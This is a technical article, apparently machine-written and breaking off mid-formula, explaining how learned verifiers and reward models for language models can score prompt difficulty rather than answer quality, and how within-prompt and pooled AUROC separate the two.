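# Learned verifiers that grade task difficulty instead of solution quality

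## What learned verifiers are and how they are trained on groups of answers

A learned verifier is a model that takes a question and a proposed answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use these numbers to pick the best of several answers, to choose training data, and to reward a model while it trains. The verifier is usually a language model itself. Its developer replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, then trains the result on answers of known quality. The training data tends to include many answers to the same question, so a verifier can score well by recognising which questions usually get right answers, without judging each answer.

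A *prompt* is the question or task given to a model (studies of mathematics and code also call it the problem). A *rollout* is one complete answer that a model generates for a prompt. Language models choose each word partly at random, so repeated tries at one prompt give different rollouts, some right and some wrong. All the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*, and a *mixed group* contains at least one correct and at least one incorrect rollout. The share of correct rollouts in a group is the prompt's *pass rate*, or base rate. A low pass rate means the prompt is difficult for the model that produced the rollouts, so a problem that a small model solves one time in ten may be trivial for a larger one.

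### An early example from grade-school mathematics

Much of the current approach comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. They used GSM8K, a new collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and kept 7,500 for training. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model on those marks to output the probability that a solution is correct. Its training data contained about 750,000 labelled solutions to only 7,500 different problems.

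At test time, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each unseen problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain they compared to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

All 100 candidates answer the same problem, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt, called a *prompt constant*, shifts all 100 scores equally and doesn't affect which candidate is chosen. This gain therefore cannot have come from spotting easy problems. For the same reason, the result doesn't show how much the raw scores also tracked difficulty.

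Two results also suggested that the verifier's skill was shallow. A large answering model with a small verifier did much better than a small answering model with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics". Accuracy also began to fall beyond about 400 candidates per problem. They attributed the drop to a wider search turning up more wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

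### What the different scorers predict

The 2021 verifier was what researchers now call an *outcome reward model*. It judges a finished answer as a whole. (A *reward model* is any verifier whose score someone uses to train a model or to select its answers.) Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and $p$ is the verifier's predicted probability of correctness. A confident mistake costs a great deal, a hesitant one less. The formula contains one answer and one label. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, each sample gets its label independently, and nothing requires a comparison with another answer to the same prompt.

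These labels are easy to produce when a program can check the result. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer, and in coding, it runs unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the submitted code behaves as it should. These checks are imperfect. For example, answer matching marks a solution correct even if it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

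*Process reward models* score each step of an answer. Their labels are harder to get, because no simple program can check whether a step in an argument is sound. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label steps, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Their model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and they multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would give about 0.4. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model on 100 sampled solutions per problem, the same group size as in 2021.

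Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used no human labels in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times, and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. If three did, the step could receive a soft label of 3/8, or a hard label of 1 because at least one continuation succeeded. They trained on the hard labels for convenience.

Such a label estimates the chance of reaching a correct final answer from that step, rather than measuring whether the step is valid. This chance depends on the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the model that writes the continuations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish this chance from validity in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, and note that a logically correct step need not raise the probability of a correct final answer. Models that judge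 validity and models that estimate this chance are both called "process reward models", which causes some confusion.

For many tasks there is no correct answer to match. Nobody can check a poem or a piece of advice against a key, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a *preference reward model* on the choices. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

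$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b),$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a probability of about 0.73. So do scores of 102 and 101. Only the difference counts, and since both answers belong to the same prompt, a prompt constant cancels out of the training loss altogether.

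Preference data also come in groups. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Pairs from the same prompt are too similar to count as separate evidence, so the researchers treated all the pairs from a prompt as a single training example.

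Developers can make training pairs without human preference judgments by matching a right and a wrong solution to the same mathematics problem. Lambert still counts a model trained on these pairs as a Bradley-Terry model, because the classification depends on the loss, not on where the labels came from.

A *value model*, or critic, predicts the average final reward a model will receive from a given point, which may be halfway through an answer or before the first word. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the right prediction before the first word is the model's pass rate on the prompt. The value model's whole task at that point is therefore to estimate how difficult the prompt is for the model. Developers fit value models to rollouts from the model they are currently training, so the right predictions change as that model improves.

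The same score can also come from different kinds of models, which matters when comparing studies. Besides trained reward models and value models, researchers use *probes*, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations without changing the model, and *prompted judges*, general-purpose language models that receive written instructions, the prompt and one or more answers, and write a verdict. An off-the-shelf judge has not been trained on a labelled set of grouped rollouts, so the effects of such training on a reward model or probe can't be assumed to apply to it.

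### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a verifier is *best-of-N*, which means sampling N answers to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the comparison among those N answers affects the choice. Cobbe's test used N = 100. Lightman and colleagues evaluated reward models mainly by best-of-N, reasoning that a more reliable model will pick the correct solution more often.

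Filtering training data works much the same way, except that the developer then fine-tunes the model on the answers that are kept. The developer can keep the best answer to each prompt, or rank all the answers to all the prompts in a single list and keep the top ones. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four answers each, both rules keep five answers, but the second keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another. A prompt constant therefore has no effect under the first rule, but under the second it can determine which prompts the model trains on.

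The third use is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, receives rewards for them, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned more. An automatic checker can supply the reward if the task has one. A learned verifier can take its place when reference answers are missing or expensive, or when the developer wants feedback on intermediate steps.

Raw rewards make a noisy training signal, so most methods first subtract an estimate of what the model would have earned on average. The difference is the *advantage*. Older methods used a value model for the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the group supplies its own average. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers to each question, scored them with a reward model, and computed for each answer $i$

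$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. This step is *group normalization*; some variants subtract the mean and skip the division. Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less so. Adding 10 to all four rewards would change nothing.

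The method needs variety within the group of sampled answers. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes how the advantages vanish and learning stalls when the answers are too alike.

### AUROC, and a scorer that only knows the prompt

Researchers often want to grade a verifier without running any of these procedures. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect verifier gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

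Suppose there are four answers. The two correct ones score 0.8 and 0.4, and the two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

The two answers need not respond to the same prompt. *Pooled AUROC* compares answers from the whole test set, regardless of prompt. *Within-prompt AUROC* compares answers from the same group, and *across-prompt AUROC* compares answers from different groups. Best-of-N chooses among answers to one prompt, so within-prompt AUROC is the relevant measure for a verifier used that way, and it can differ greatly from pooled AUROC.

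Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly in nine of ten rollouts and a hard prompt correctly in one of ten. A scorer that gives every answer to the easy prompt 0.9 and every answer to the hard prompt 0.1 is a *difficulty-only scorer*, because it could produce these scores without reading the answers.

The scorer looks good by several ordinary standards. Exactly 90 percent of the answers it rates at 0.9 are correct, as are exactly 10 percent of those it rates at 0.1. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a correct answer to the easy prompt scores higher than an incorrect answer to the hard one. Another 18 are ties between answers to the same prompt, and in the remaining pair the incorrect answer scores higher.

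Best-of-10 selection with this scorer is equivalent to picking an answer at random, which is right nine times in ten on the easy prompt and one time in ten on the hard one. Filtering for the ten highest scores overall keeps every answer to the easy prompt, including the wrong one, and discards the only correct answer to the hard prompt. The scorer provides no training signal in group-relative reinforcement learning because, as *RePO* (2025) notes of GRPO, equal rewards across a group make every advantage zero. Its within-prompt AUROC is 0.5 on both prompts, meaning that it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same problem.

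## Why training on pooled answers rewards knowing the prompt

The difficulty-only scorer is an extreme case, but ordinary training pushes verifiers some way towards it. When a developer pools the answers to many prompts and trains a verifier to predict each label separately, the verifier can lower its loss in two ways. It can learn which prompts the answering model usually gets right, or it can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. The loss counts both equally, and the first is usually much easier.

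### How much of the label the prompt explains

Let $X$ be a prompt, $R$ an answer to it, and $Y$ the label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Let $p(x)$ be the pass rate of prompt $x$. The law of total variance splits the variance of the label into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p(X)) + \mathbb{E}[\,p(X)(1-p(X))\,].$$

The first part measures how much pass rates differ between prompts. The second is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied this identity to benchmark scores, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses it to separate variation between questions from variation between a model's repeated answers. In a verifier's training labels, the first part is the variance a scorer could explain from the prompt alone.

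Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have a pass rate of 0.1, with equally many answers to each. Half of all answers are correct, so the label's variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each pass rate is 0.4 from the average, so the variance between prompts is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within each prompt is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Knowing the prompt therefore explains 0.16 of the 0.25, or 64 percent of the variance.

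Verifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, and for that loss the natural unit is information. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It splits in a similar way:

$$I(Y;X,R) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;R \mid X).$$

The last term is what the answer adds for someone who already knows the prompt. In the example, a verifier that knows nothing predicts 0.5 every time and has a loss of 1 bit per answer. If it can recognise the two kinds of prompt, it predicts 0.9 or 0.1, and its loss falls to

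$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The verifier has gained 0.53 bits without judging any answers. Reading them can add at most another 0.47 bits, and only if the verifier never makes a mistake.

The share of variance that the prompt explains depends heavily on how far apart the pass rates are. It would be only 4 percent with pass rates of 0.6 and 0.4, but 96 percent with 0.99 and 0.01.

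Real benchmarks can be as lopsided as the example. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. Differences between problems accounted for 74 percent of the variance in pass-or-fail results for the median model, with a range of 59 to 95 percent across models. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. These runs used a temperature of 0.3, while researchers who sample many answers commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. Higher temperatures make a model's answers more varied, so the prompt's share of the variance would probably be lower in a typical verifier's training set. The share also varies by task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), it ranged from 30 to 77 percent on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and from 50 to 71 percent on FRAMES, which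 tests the retrieval of facts from several documents.

Small groups add another problem because many contain only right answers or only wrong ones. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that all $G$ answers in a group agree as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate. For a pass rate of 0.9 and groups of eight, that is 43 percent. In the paper's mathematics training run, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and groups of eight, about 54 percent of groups were unanimous. The paper studies reinforcement learning, but the same arithmetic applies to a verifier's training data. A unanimous group provides evidence about how hard the prompt is, but no right and wrong answers to compare.

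### Why training picks up difficulty first

Training favours features of the prompt from the first steps. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a verifier's logit (its raw score before the logistic function) is $\hat p - y$, the predicted probability minus the label. Suppose an untrained verifier predicts 0.5 for everything and is trained on 100 answers to an easy prompt, 90 of them correct. Each correct answer pushes the logit up by 0.5, and each incorrect one pushes it down by 0.5. A weight that responds only to the prompt receives all 100 pushes, for a net upward push of 40. A weight that responds to some feature of the answers gets a consistent push only if that feature correlates with correctness.

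Once the prediction for this prompt reaches 0.9, the pushes balance. The 90 correct answers push up by 0.1 each and the 10 incorrect ones push down by 0.9 each, for a total of 9 in each direction. From then on, the verifier can lower the loss on this prompt only by telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The loss always rewards this, but it is harder to learn than the prompt's average, and training may end before the verifier has learned much of it.

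Difficulty is easy to learn partly because a question's wording reveals much of it. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several cues in datasets of factual questions. One is the subject, since a model may be strong in science and weak in history. Another is the format, since a guess has an even chance of being right on a question with two options and almost none on an open one. A model can also learn which questions tend to have faulty labels, such as one whose answer key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field and so marks some correct answers wrong.

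Crude features can help predict whether a model will solve a problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) predicted whether two small models would solve problems from the MATH benchmark with an AUROC of 0.83, using each problem's rated difficulty, its topic, five simple counts such as the number of characters, and the identity of the model. That test covered only 17 problems, and a verifier wouldn't normally see the difficulty rating. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), even a probe on a randomly initialised copy of a language model predicted errors on financial questions from surface features of the text, with an AUROC of 0.625.

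A trained model's activations can predict its success much better than surface features of the prompt do. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a model's activations after it had read the question but before it began to answer. For a small mathematics model, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for a predictor based on word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. For a small coding model, the probe reached 0.91, but word frequencies alone reached 0.86, so most of that signal was in the vocabulary. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar result on 444 programming tasks, with 0.881 for the probe and 0.657 for prompt length. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found the signal in models of 7 to 70 billion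 parameters, and their probes, trained on trivia questions, also worked on other factual datasets. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that those probes worked much less well on grade-school mathematics.

*DRIFT* (2026) compares the same detector applied to either the question or the answer. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, the detector achieved AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.87 from the question alone, and using the answer instead raised them by only 0.02 to 0.07.

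These probe results show that the information is available, but not that a trained reward model uses it. A verifier usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it probably has similar features to draw on. However, when Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from low to high, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Bulut found that difficulty also fades from the activations as a model writes. A probe on the most recent tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 0.849 after four tokens and only about 0.55 from the 32nd token on. This fading matters less for a verifier that has the prompt in its input, because it can still attend to the prompt.

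Checking an answer takes more work than recognising a difficult problem. The verifier has to follow an argument or work out what a program does, and the mistake that spoils one solution may never occur in another. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, verifiers overtook plain fine-tuning only once there were enough training problems, and larger verifiers needed fewer problems than smaller ones. This is consistent with a model having to learn to judge answers from many different problems, although the experiment didn't separate that skill from recognising difficulty.

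### Memorised prompts and leaky test sets

The GSM8K verifier trained for a single epoch, meaning one pass over its data. But the data held 100 answers to each problem, so in that one pass the verifier met every problem 100 times. A large model can simply memorise that one problem usually comes with the label 1 and another with the label 0. To collect all of $I(Y;X)$ on the training set, it would need to remember 7,500 pass rates, which is far less than the 750,000 labels they summarise. (The pairwise loss for preference models doesn't reward this, because the prompt constant cancels.)

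These memorised pass rates are useless on a new prompt, so testing on new prompts should expose the problem, but many tests reuse prompts from training. If a researcher shuffles all the answers together and sets aside a quarter of them for testing, most of that quarter will be new answers to prompts that are also in the training set.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured the effect. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained detectors on a language model's hidden states to recognise wrong answers. With a random 75/25 split of the answers, a question stays on one side only if all ten of its answers land there, so the chance that it appears on both sides is

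$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944.$$

In their data the actual overlap was between 92.6 and 95.7 percent. They then trained their own detector, LOTUS, and two earlier ones, HARP and ACT-ViT, under both kinds of split, keeping the answers, labels, features and training procedure the same. The table gives pooled AUROC for answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first for the split by question and then for the split by answer.

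| Detector | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.677 → 0.810 | 0.775 → 0.852 | 0.888 → 0.925 | 0.799 → 0.918 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.791 → 0.829 | 0.854 → 0.876 | 0.928 → 0.936 | 0.828 → 0.868 |
| LOTUS | 0.793 → 0.911 | 0.878 → 0.940 | 0.917 → 0.941 | 0.879 → 0.947 |

Splitting by answer raised every score, by under 0.01 in some cases and over 0.13 in others. It can also change which method looks better. On TyDiQA-GP, ACT-ViT beats HARP when the test questions are new but loses when they also appear in training. The mistake is hard to spot from a published table because the two splits produce training and test sets of almost the same size. HARP's released code splits by answer, and ACT-ViT's does something similar.

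Some of this inflation may come from memorised answers rather than memorised difficulty. If a question has one fixed correct answer, a detector can memorise it and use it to separate right from wrong answers to that question. Pooled AUROC doesn't distinguish the two kinds of memorising, and neither helps on a new question.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) shows that memorising training examples can lower a probe's test accuracy. Its dataset consists of pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in training and the other in the test set, a probe's accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, far below chance. A probe that had memorised the training example would tend to give its near-copy the same label, which was wrong. When the researchers kept each pair together, accuracy was 0.56.

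Different questions can also overlap. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A probe scored an AUROC of 0.730 when all the questions about a person stayed on one side of the split and 0.904 when they didn't, though another detail of the test procedure also changed. Leakage was smaller in *Confidently Wrong*, where questions that shared a source document raised AUROC by at most 0.03.

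The remedy is to keep every answer to a prompt on the same side of the split. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) does this for classifiers of harmful responses, where 16 models had answered each question, and *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) does it at every stage from training to choosing thresholds. But this only stops a verifier from scoring well by memorising particular prompts. A verifier that has learned to recognise hard problems in general will also recognise new ones, so it will still score well on a properly separated test set.

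### Difficulty cues inside the answer

Hiding the prompt from the verifier wouldn't help much. The information in the label can also split in the opposite order:

$$I(Y;X,R) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X \mid R).$$

A worked solution usually repeats enough of the question that a reader could guess the question. The last term is then close to zero, and a verifier that sees only the answer still has nearly all the information about difficulty.

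Length is the most obvious cue. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer chains of reasoning on competition problems that human students had found harder, even when it solved those problems reliably. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) predicted correctness on GSM8K from length features alone with an AUROC of 0.687, against 0.569 for features based on the model's confidence in its own words. However, Kirin had capped answers at 224 tokens, and a later run on other problems showed that many answers labeled "incorrect" under that cap had been cut off. Length was probably predicting the cutoff as well as the difficulty.

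A correlation between length and correctness that holds across prompts can also reverse within a single prompt. Incorrect solutions in the benchmark built for *OPV* (2025) have slightly more steps than correct ones, which is consistent with harder problems getting longer answers. But Bulut found two problems on which the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. A verifier that had learned to score long answers lower would pick the wrong answers on those two problems.

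Signs of hesitation early in an answer evidently also reflect both how hard the question is and how well the attempt is going. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated any answer, and got an AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, a few simple facts about the question combined with the model's confidence did about as well as the probe, so difficulty could explain much of the result. It couldn't explain all of it, because the probe scored the correct answer higher 74 percent of the time when given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

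### The case for using the base rate

One can argue that a verifier ought to use difficulty. Cross-entropy is lowest when the verifier outputs the true probability that the answer is correct, given everything it can see. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of that probability are

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,r)}{P(Y=0\mid x,r)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} + \log\frac{P(r\mid x,Y=1)}{P(r\mid x,Y=0)}.$$

The first term on the right is the base rate. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often this answer appears among correct answers to the prompt with how often it appears among incorrect ones. An ideal verifier adds the two. A verifier that left out the base rate would discard evidence, like a doctor who ignored how common a disease is.

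In the earlier example, the odds of correctness before reading an answer are 9 to 1 on the easy prompt and 1 to 9 on the hard one. If an answer to the easy prompt contains a suspicious step that is three times as common in incorrect answers as in correct ones, its odds drop to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If an answer to the hard prompt has a promising feature that is three times as common in correct answers, its odds rise to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. The ideal verifier is right to rank the suspicious answer above the promising one, because the suspicious answer is three times as likely to be correct.

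Using the base rate does not harm ranking within a prompt, because all the answers to one prompt share it and the likelihood ratio alone decides their order. If the prompt and the answer together determine whether the answer is correct, a perfect verifier gives every correct answer a probability of 1 and every incorrect one a probability of 0, whatever the base rate. It therefore ranks perfectly both within and across prompts. Bulut notes that ranking by pass rate is the best that any score based only on the question can do. A difficulty-only scorer can have the same first term as the perfect verifier, but it is flawed because its second term is zero for every answer.

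The argument is sound if the base rate stays the same between training and use. But a prompt's pass rate depends on the model and on how its answers are sampled. Seo and colleagues report that predictors that rely on cues in the question often fail on data unlike their training set. Suppose a verifier has learned the hard prompt's base rate of 0.1 from a weak model's answers, and a developer then applies it to a stronger model that solves the prompt nine times in ten. Even if the verifier's likelihood ratios are still exactly right, its odds for every answer to that prompt are 81 times too low. The order of the answers doesn't change, but an answer with an even chance of being correct gets a score of about 0.01.

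## Measuring judgment within a prompt and across prompts

Suppose two verifiers both have a pooled AUROC of 0.90. The first is the difficulty-only scorer from the earlier example. The second ignores difficulty and ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one nine times in ten, whether or not they come from the same prompt. The second would greatly help a developer choose among ten answers to one problem, while the first would not help at all. Telling them apart requires splitting the AUROC into a within-prompt part and an across-prompt part.

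### Splitting the pooled AUROC

The pooled AUROC averages over every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer in the test set. Some pairs come from a single prompt and the rest from two different prompts. If $\lambda$ is the share that come from a single prompt, then, as Bulut writes it,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{across}}.$$

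Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove a more general version for data divided into any set of clusters. They focus on credit scoring and fraud detection, where a good overall AUC can hide a group of customers whom the model ranks badly. In their toy example, six items in two clusters make nine pairs, and the model ranks eight of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.889. Four of the pairs lie inside a cluster, including the one ranked incorrectly, so the AUC is 0.75 within clusters and 1 across them. Sudjianto and Liu present this as the first formal decomposition of its kind, but *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) had already split AUC into within-group and cross-group parts.

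With many prompts, $\lambda$ is tiny. Take 1,000 prompts with ten rollouts each, where half the prompts have nine correct answers and half have one. That makes 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect answers, or 25 million pairs. Each prompt supplies only 9 × 1 = 9 pairs of its own, or 9,000 in all, so $\lambda$ = 9,000 / 25,000,000 = 0.00036. For the difficulty-only scorer,

$$0.00036 \times 0.50 + 0.99964 \times 0.90014 \approx 0.90.$$

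Now suppose the prompts all have slightly different scores, and someone improves the scorer so that it ranks the ten answers to each prompt perfectly without moving any of them past an answer to another prompt. The within-prompt AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1, but the pooled AUROC rises only from 0.9000 to 0.9002.

When all groups are the same size, $\lambda$ equals the within-prompt share of the label's variance divided by the number of prompts, which is 0.36 / 1,000 in the example. Sampling more answers per prompt therefore barely changes $\lambda$, but adding prompts shrinks it, and $\lambda$ is at most one over the number of prompts. With a single answer per prompt, $\lambda$ is exactly zero. Bulut points out that a pooled AUROC from such a test, however high, cannot by itself show that a predictor's scores carry any information about the individual attempt.

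Better judgment usually raises the across-prompt part too, because a verifier that can spot mistakes also uses that skill when it compares answers to different problems. The across-prompt AUROC is therefore not a pure measure of recognising difficulty. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures that with the cross-question C-index, which is how often the easier of two questions with different pass rates has the higher average score. The difficulty-only scorer gets a perfect 1 on this index. A verifier that judges every answer correctly also gets a 1, since its average score for a question is the pass rate, so only the within-prompt figure distinguishes the two.

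### Choices in computing the within-prompt figure

The within-prompt result covers only prompts that the answering model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because a unanimous group contains no correct-incorrect pairs. There may be few such prompts. Bulut had 256 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, but only 22 problems had answers that varied enough for the within-problem test. Which prompts qualify depends on the answering model, so it is risky to compare within-prompt figures from studies that used different models.

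The researcher then has to combine the groups. If $A_x$ is the AUROC among the answers to prompt $x$, the combined figure is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_x w_x A_x}{\sum_x w_x}.$$

Zhou and colleagues give every mixed question the same weight. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, weight every pair equally in their Within-Question Discrimination measure, so $w_x$ is the number of correct answers times the number of incorrect ones. With ten rollouts, an even split gives 25 pairs and a nine-to-one split gives 9. With 256 rollouts, an even split gives 16,384 pairs and a single failure gives 255, so a few evenly split prompts can dominate the average. Weighting questions equally avoids this but is noisier, because the AUROC of a nine-to-one group depends entirely on how one answer ranks. The decomposition above holds exactly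 only with pair weights. Bulut reports both pair weights and weights based on the number of failures, the latter of which favour harder problems.

These weights can change the conclusion. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) tested a model that predicted death after brain injury in 2,081 patients at 35 treatment centres. One centre had 494 of the patients, and another had 107 of the 553 deaths. They used the c-index, which extends AUROC to outcomes such as survival time. The c-index was 0.80 over all patients. Within centres, it was 0.75 when they weighted centres equally and 0.84 when they weighted each centre by the precision of its estimate, so the choice of weights determined whether the within-centre figure was below or above the pooled one.

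The statisticians recommended a random-effects model, which assumes that the centres really differ and estimates by how much. It gave an average of 0.77 and predicted a value between 0.60 and 0.95 for a new centre. A developer could use the same method to estimate how much a verifier's judgment is likely to vary across new prompts.

Ties also need a rule. Half credit gives a difficulty-only scorer 0.5, the same as guessing. Taubenfeld and colleagues' printed formula counts only pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher, so it would give the same scorer 0. Dropping ties overstates the accuracy of a verifier with a coarse scale. Suppose a judge gives equal marks in 60 percent of pairs and is right in 80 percent of the rest. Its agreement is 80 percent if ties are dropped, but 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62 percent with half credit, which is how often it would pick the better answer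 if it broke ties at random.

Answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about a verifier. To get a confidence interval, researchers therefore draw whole prompts at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each prompt drawn, recompute the figure, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The intervals can be wide. For the probe that scored 0.849 after four tokens, Bulut's interval ran from 0.735 to 0.919, based on 1,024 answers to 128 problems.

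### Grouped AUC in recommender systems

Recommender-system researchers face the same problem, with users in place of prompts and recommended items in place of answers. Some users click on a lot of what they see and others on very little, so a model can raise its overall AUC by recognising the user. The standard remedy is to compute an AUC for each user and average the results. *Enhancing Personalized Ranking With Differentiable Group AUC Optimization* (2023) reports that this grouped AUC was more consistent with online results.

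Terminology varies, though. *MMBee* (2024), on gifts in live streaming, uses "UAUC" for an equal-weight average over users and "GAUC" for an average weighted by how many items each user saw. *Enhancing Personalized Ranking* uses "GAUC" with every weight set to 1. *SAILRec* (2026) uses equal weights and skips users who lack either positive or negative examples. When *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared software libraries, their AUC values included 0.858, 0.688 and 0.283. The libraries differed in how they weighted users, whether they skipped users with only one kind of outcome, and whether they shortened the ranked list before computing AUC. If a verifier study reports "grouped AUROC" without these details, readers can't tell which calculation it used.

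### Measures of selection

AUROC takes account of the whole ranking, while best-of-N uses only the top of it. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, proposes measures closer to that use. The study concerns prompted judges, but the definitions apply to any scorer. Let $S_{x,i}$ be the verifier's score for answer $i$ to prompt $x$, and $O_{x,i}$ the answer's reference quality, which may be a grade or simply 1 or 0. The *within-prompt correlation* is the correlation that remains after subtracting each prompt's averages:

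$$r_{\text{within}} = \mathrm{Corr}\left(S_{x,i}-\bar S_x,\; O_{x,i}-\bar O_x\right).$$

In the running example, the difficulty-only scorer has an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with correctness. Its within-prompt correlation is undefined because it gives every solution to a prompt the same score. Machine-translation researchers face a similar choice when they test automatic quality metrics against human ratings. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), the field's annual competition traditionally computed correlations among translations of the same source text, switched to pooling all translations in 2021, and reported both in 2022.

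*Top-1 accuracy* is how often the verifier's highest-scored answer is the best one in its group, with ties broken at random. When answers are simply right or wrong, this becomes how often the chosen answer is right. It is easy to understand but needs a baseline, since a random choice is right half the time in the example and nine times in ten on the easy prompts. *Recovery rate* includes the baseline:

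$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[O_{\text{verifier}}]-\mathbb{E}[O_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[O_{\text{best}}]-\mathbb{E}[O_{\text{random}}]},$$

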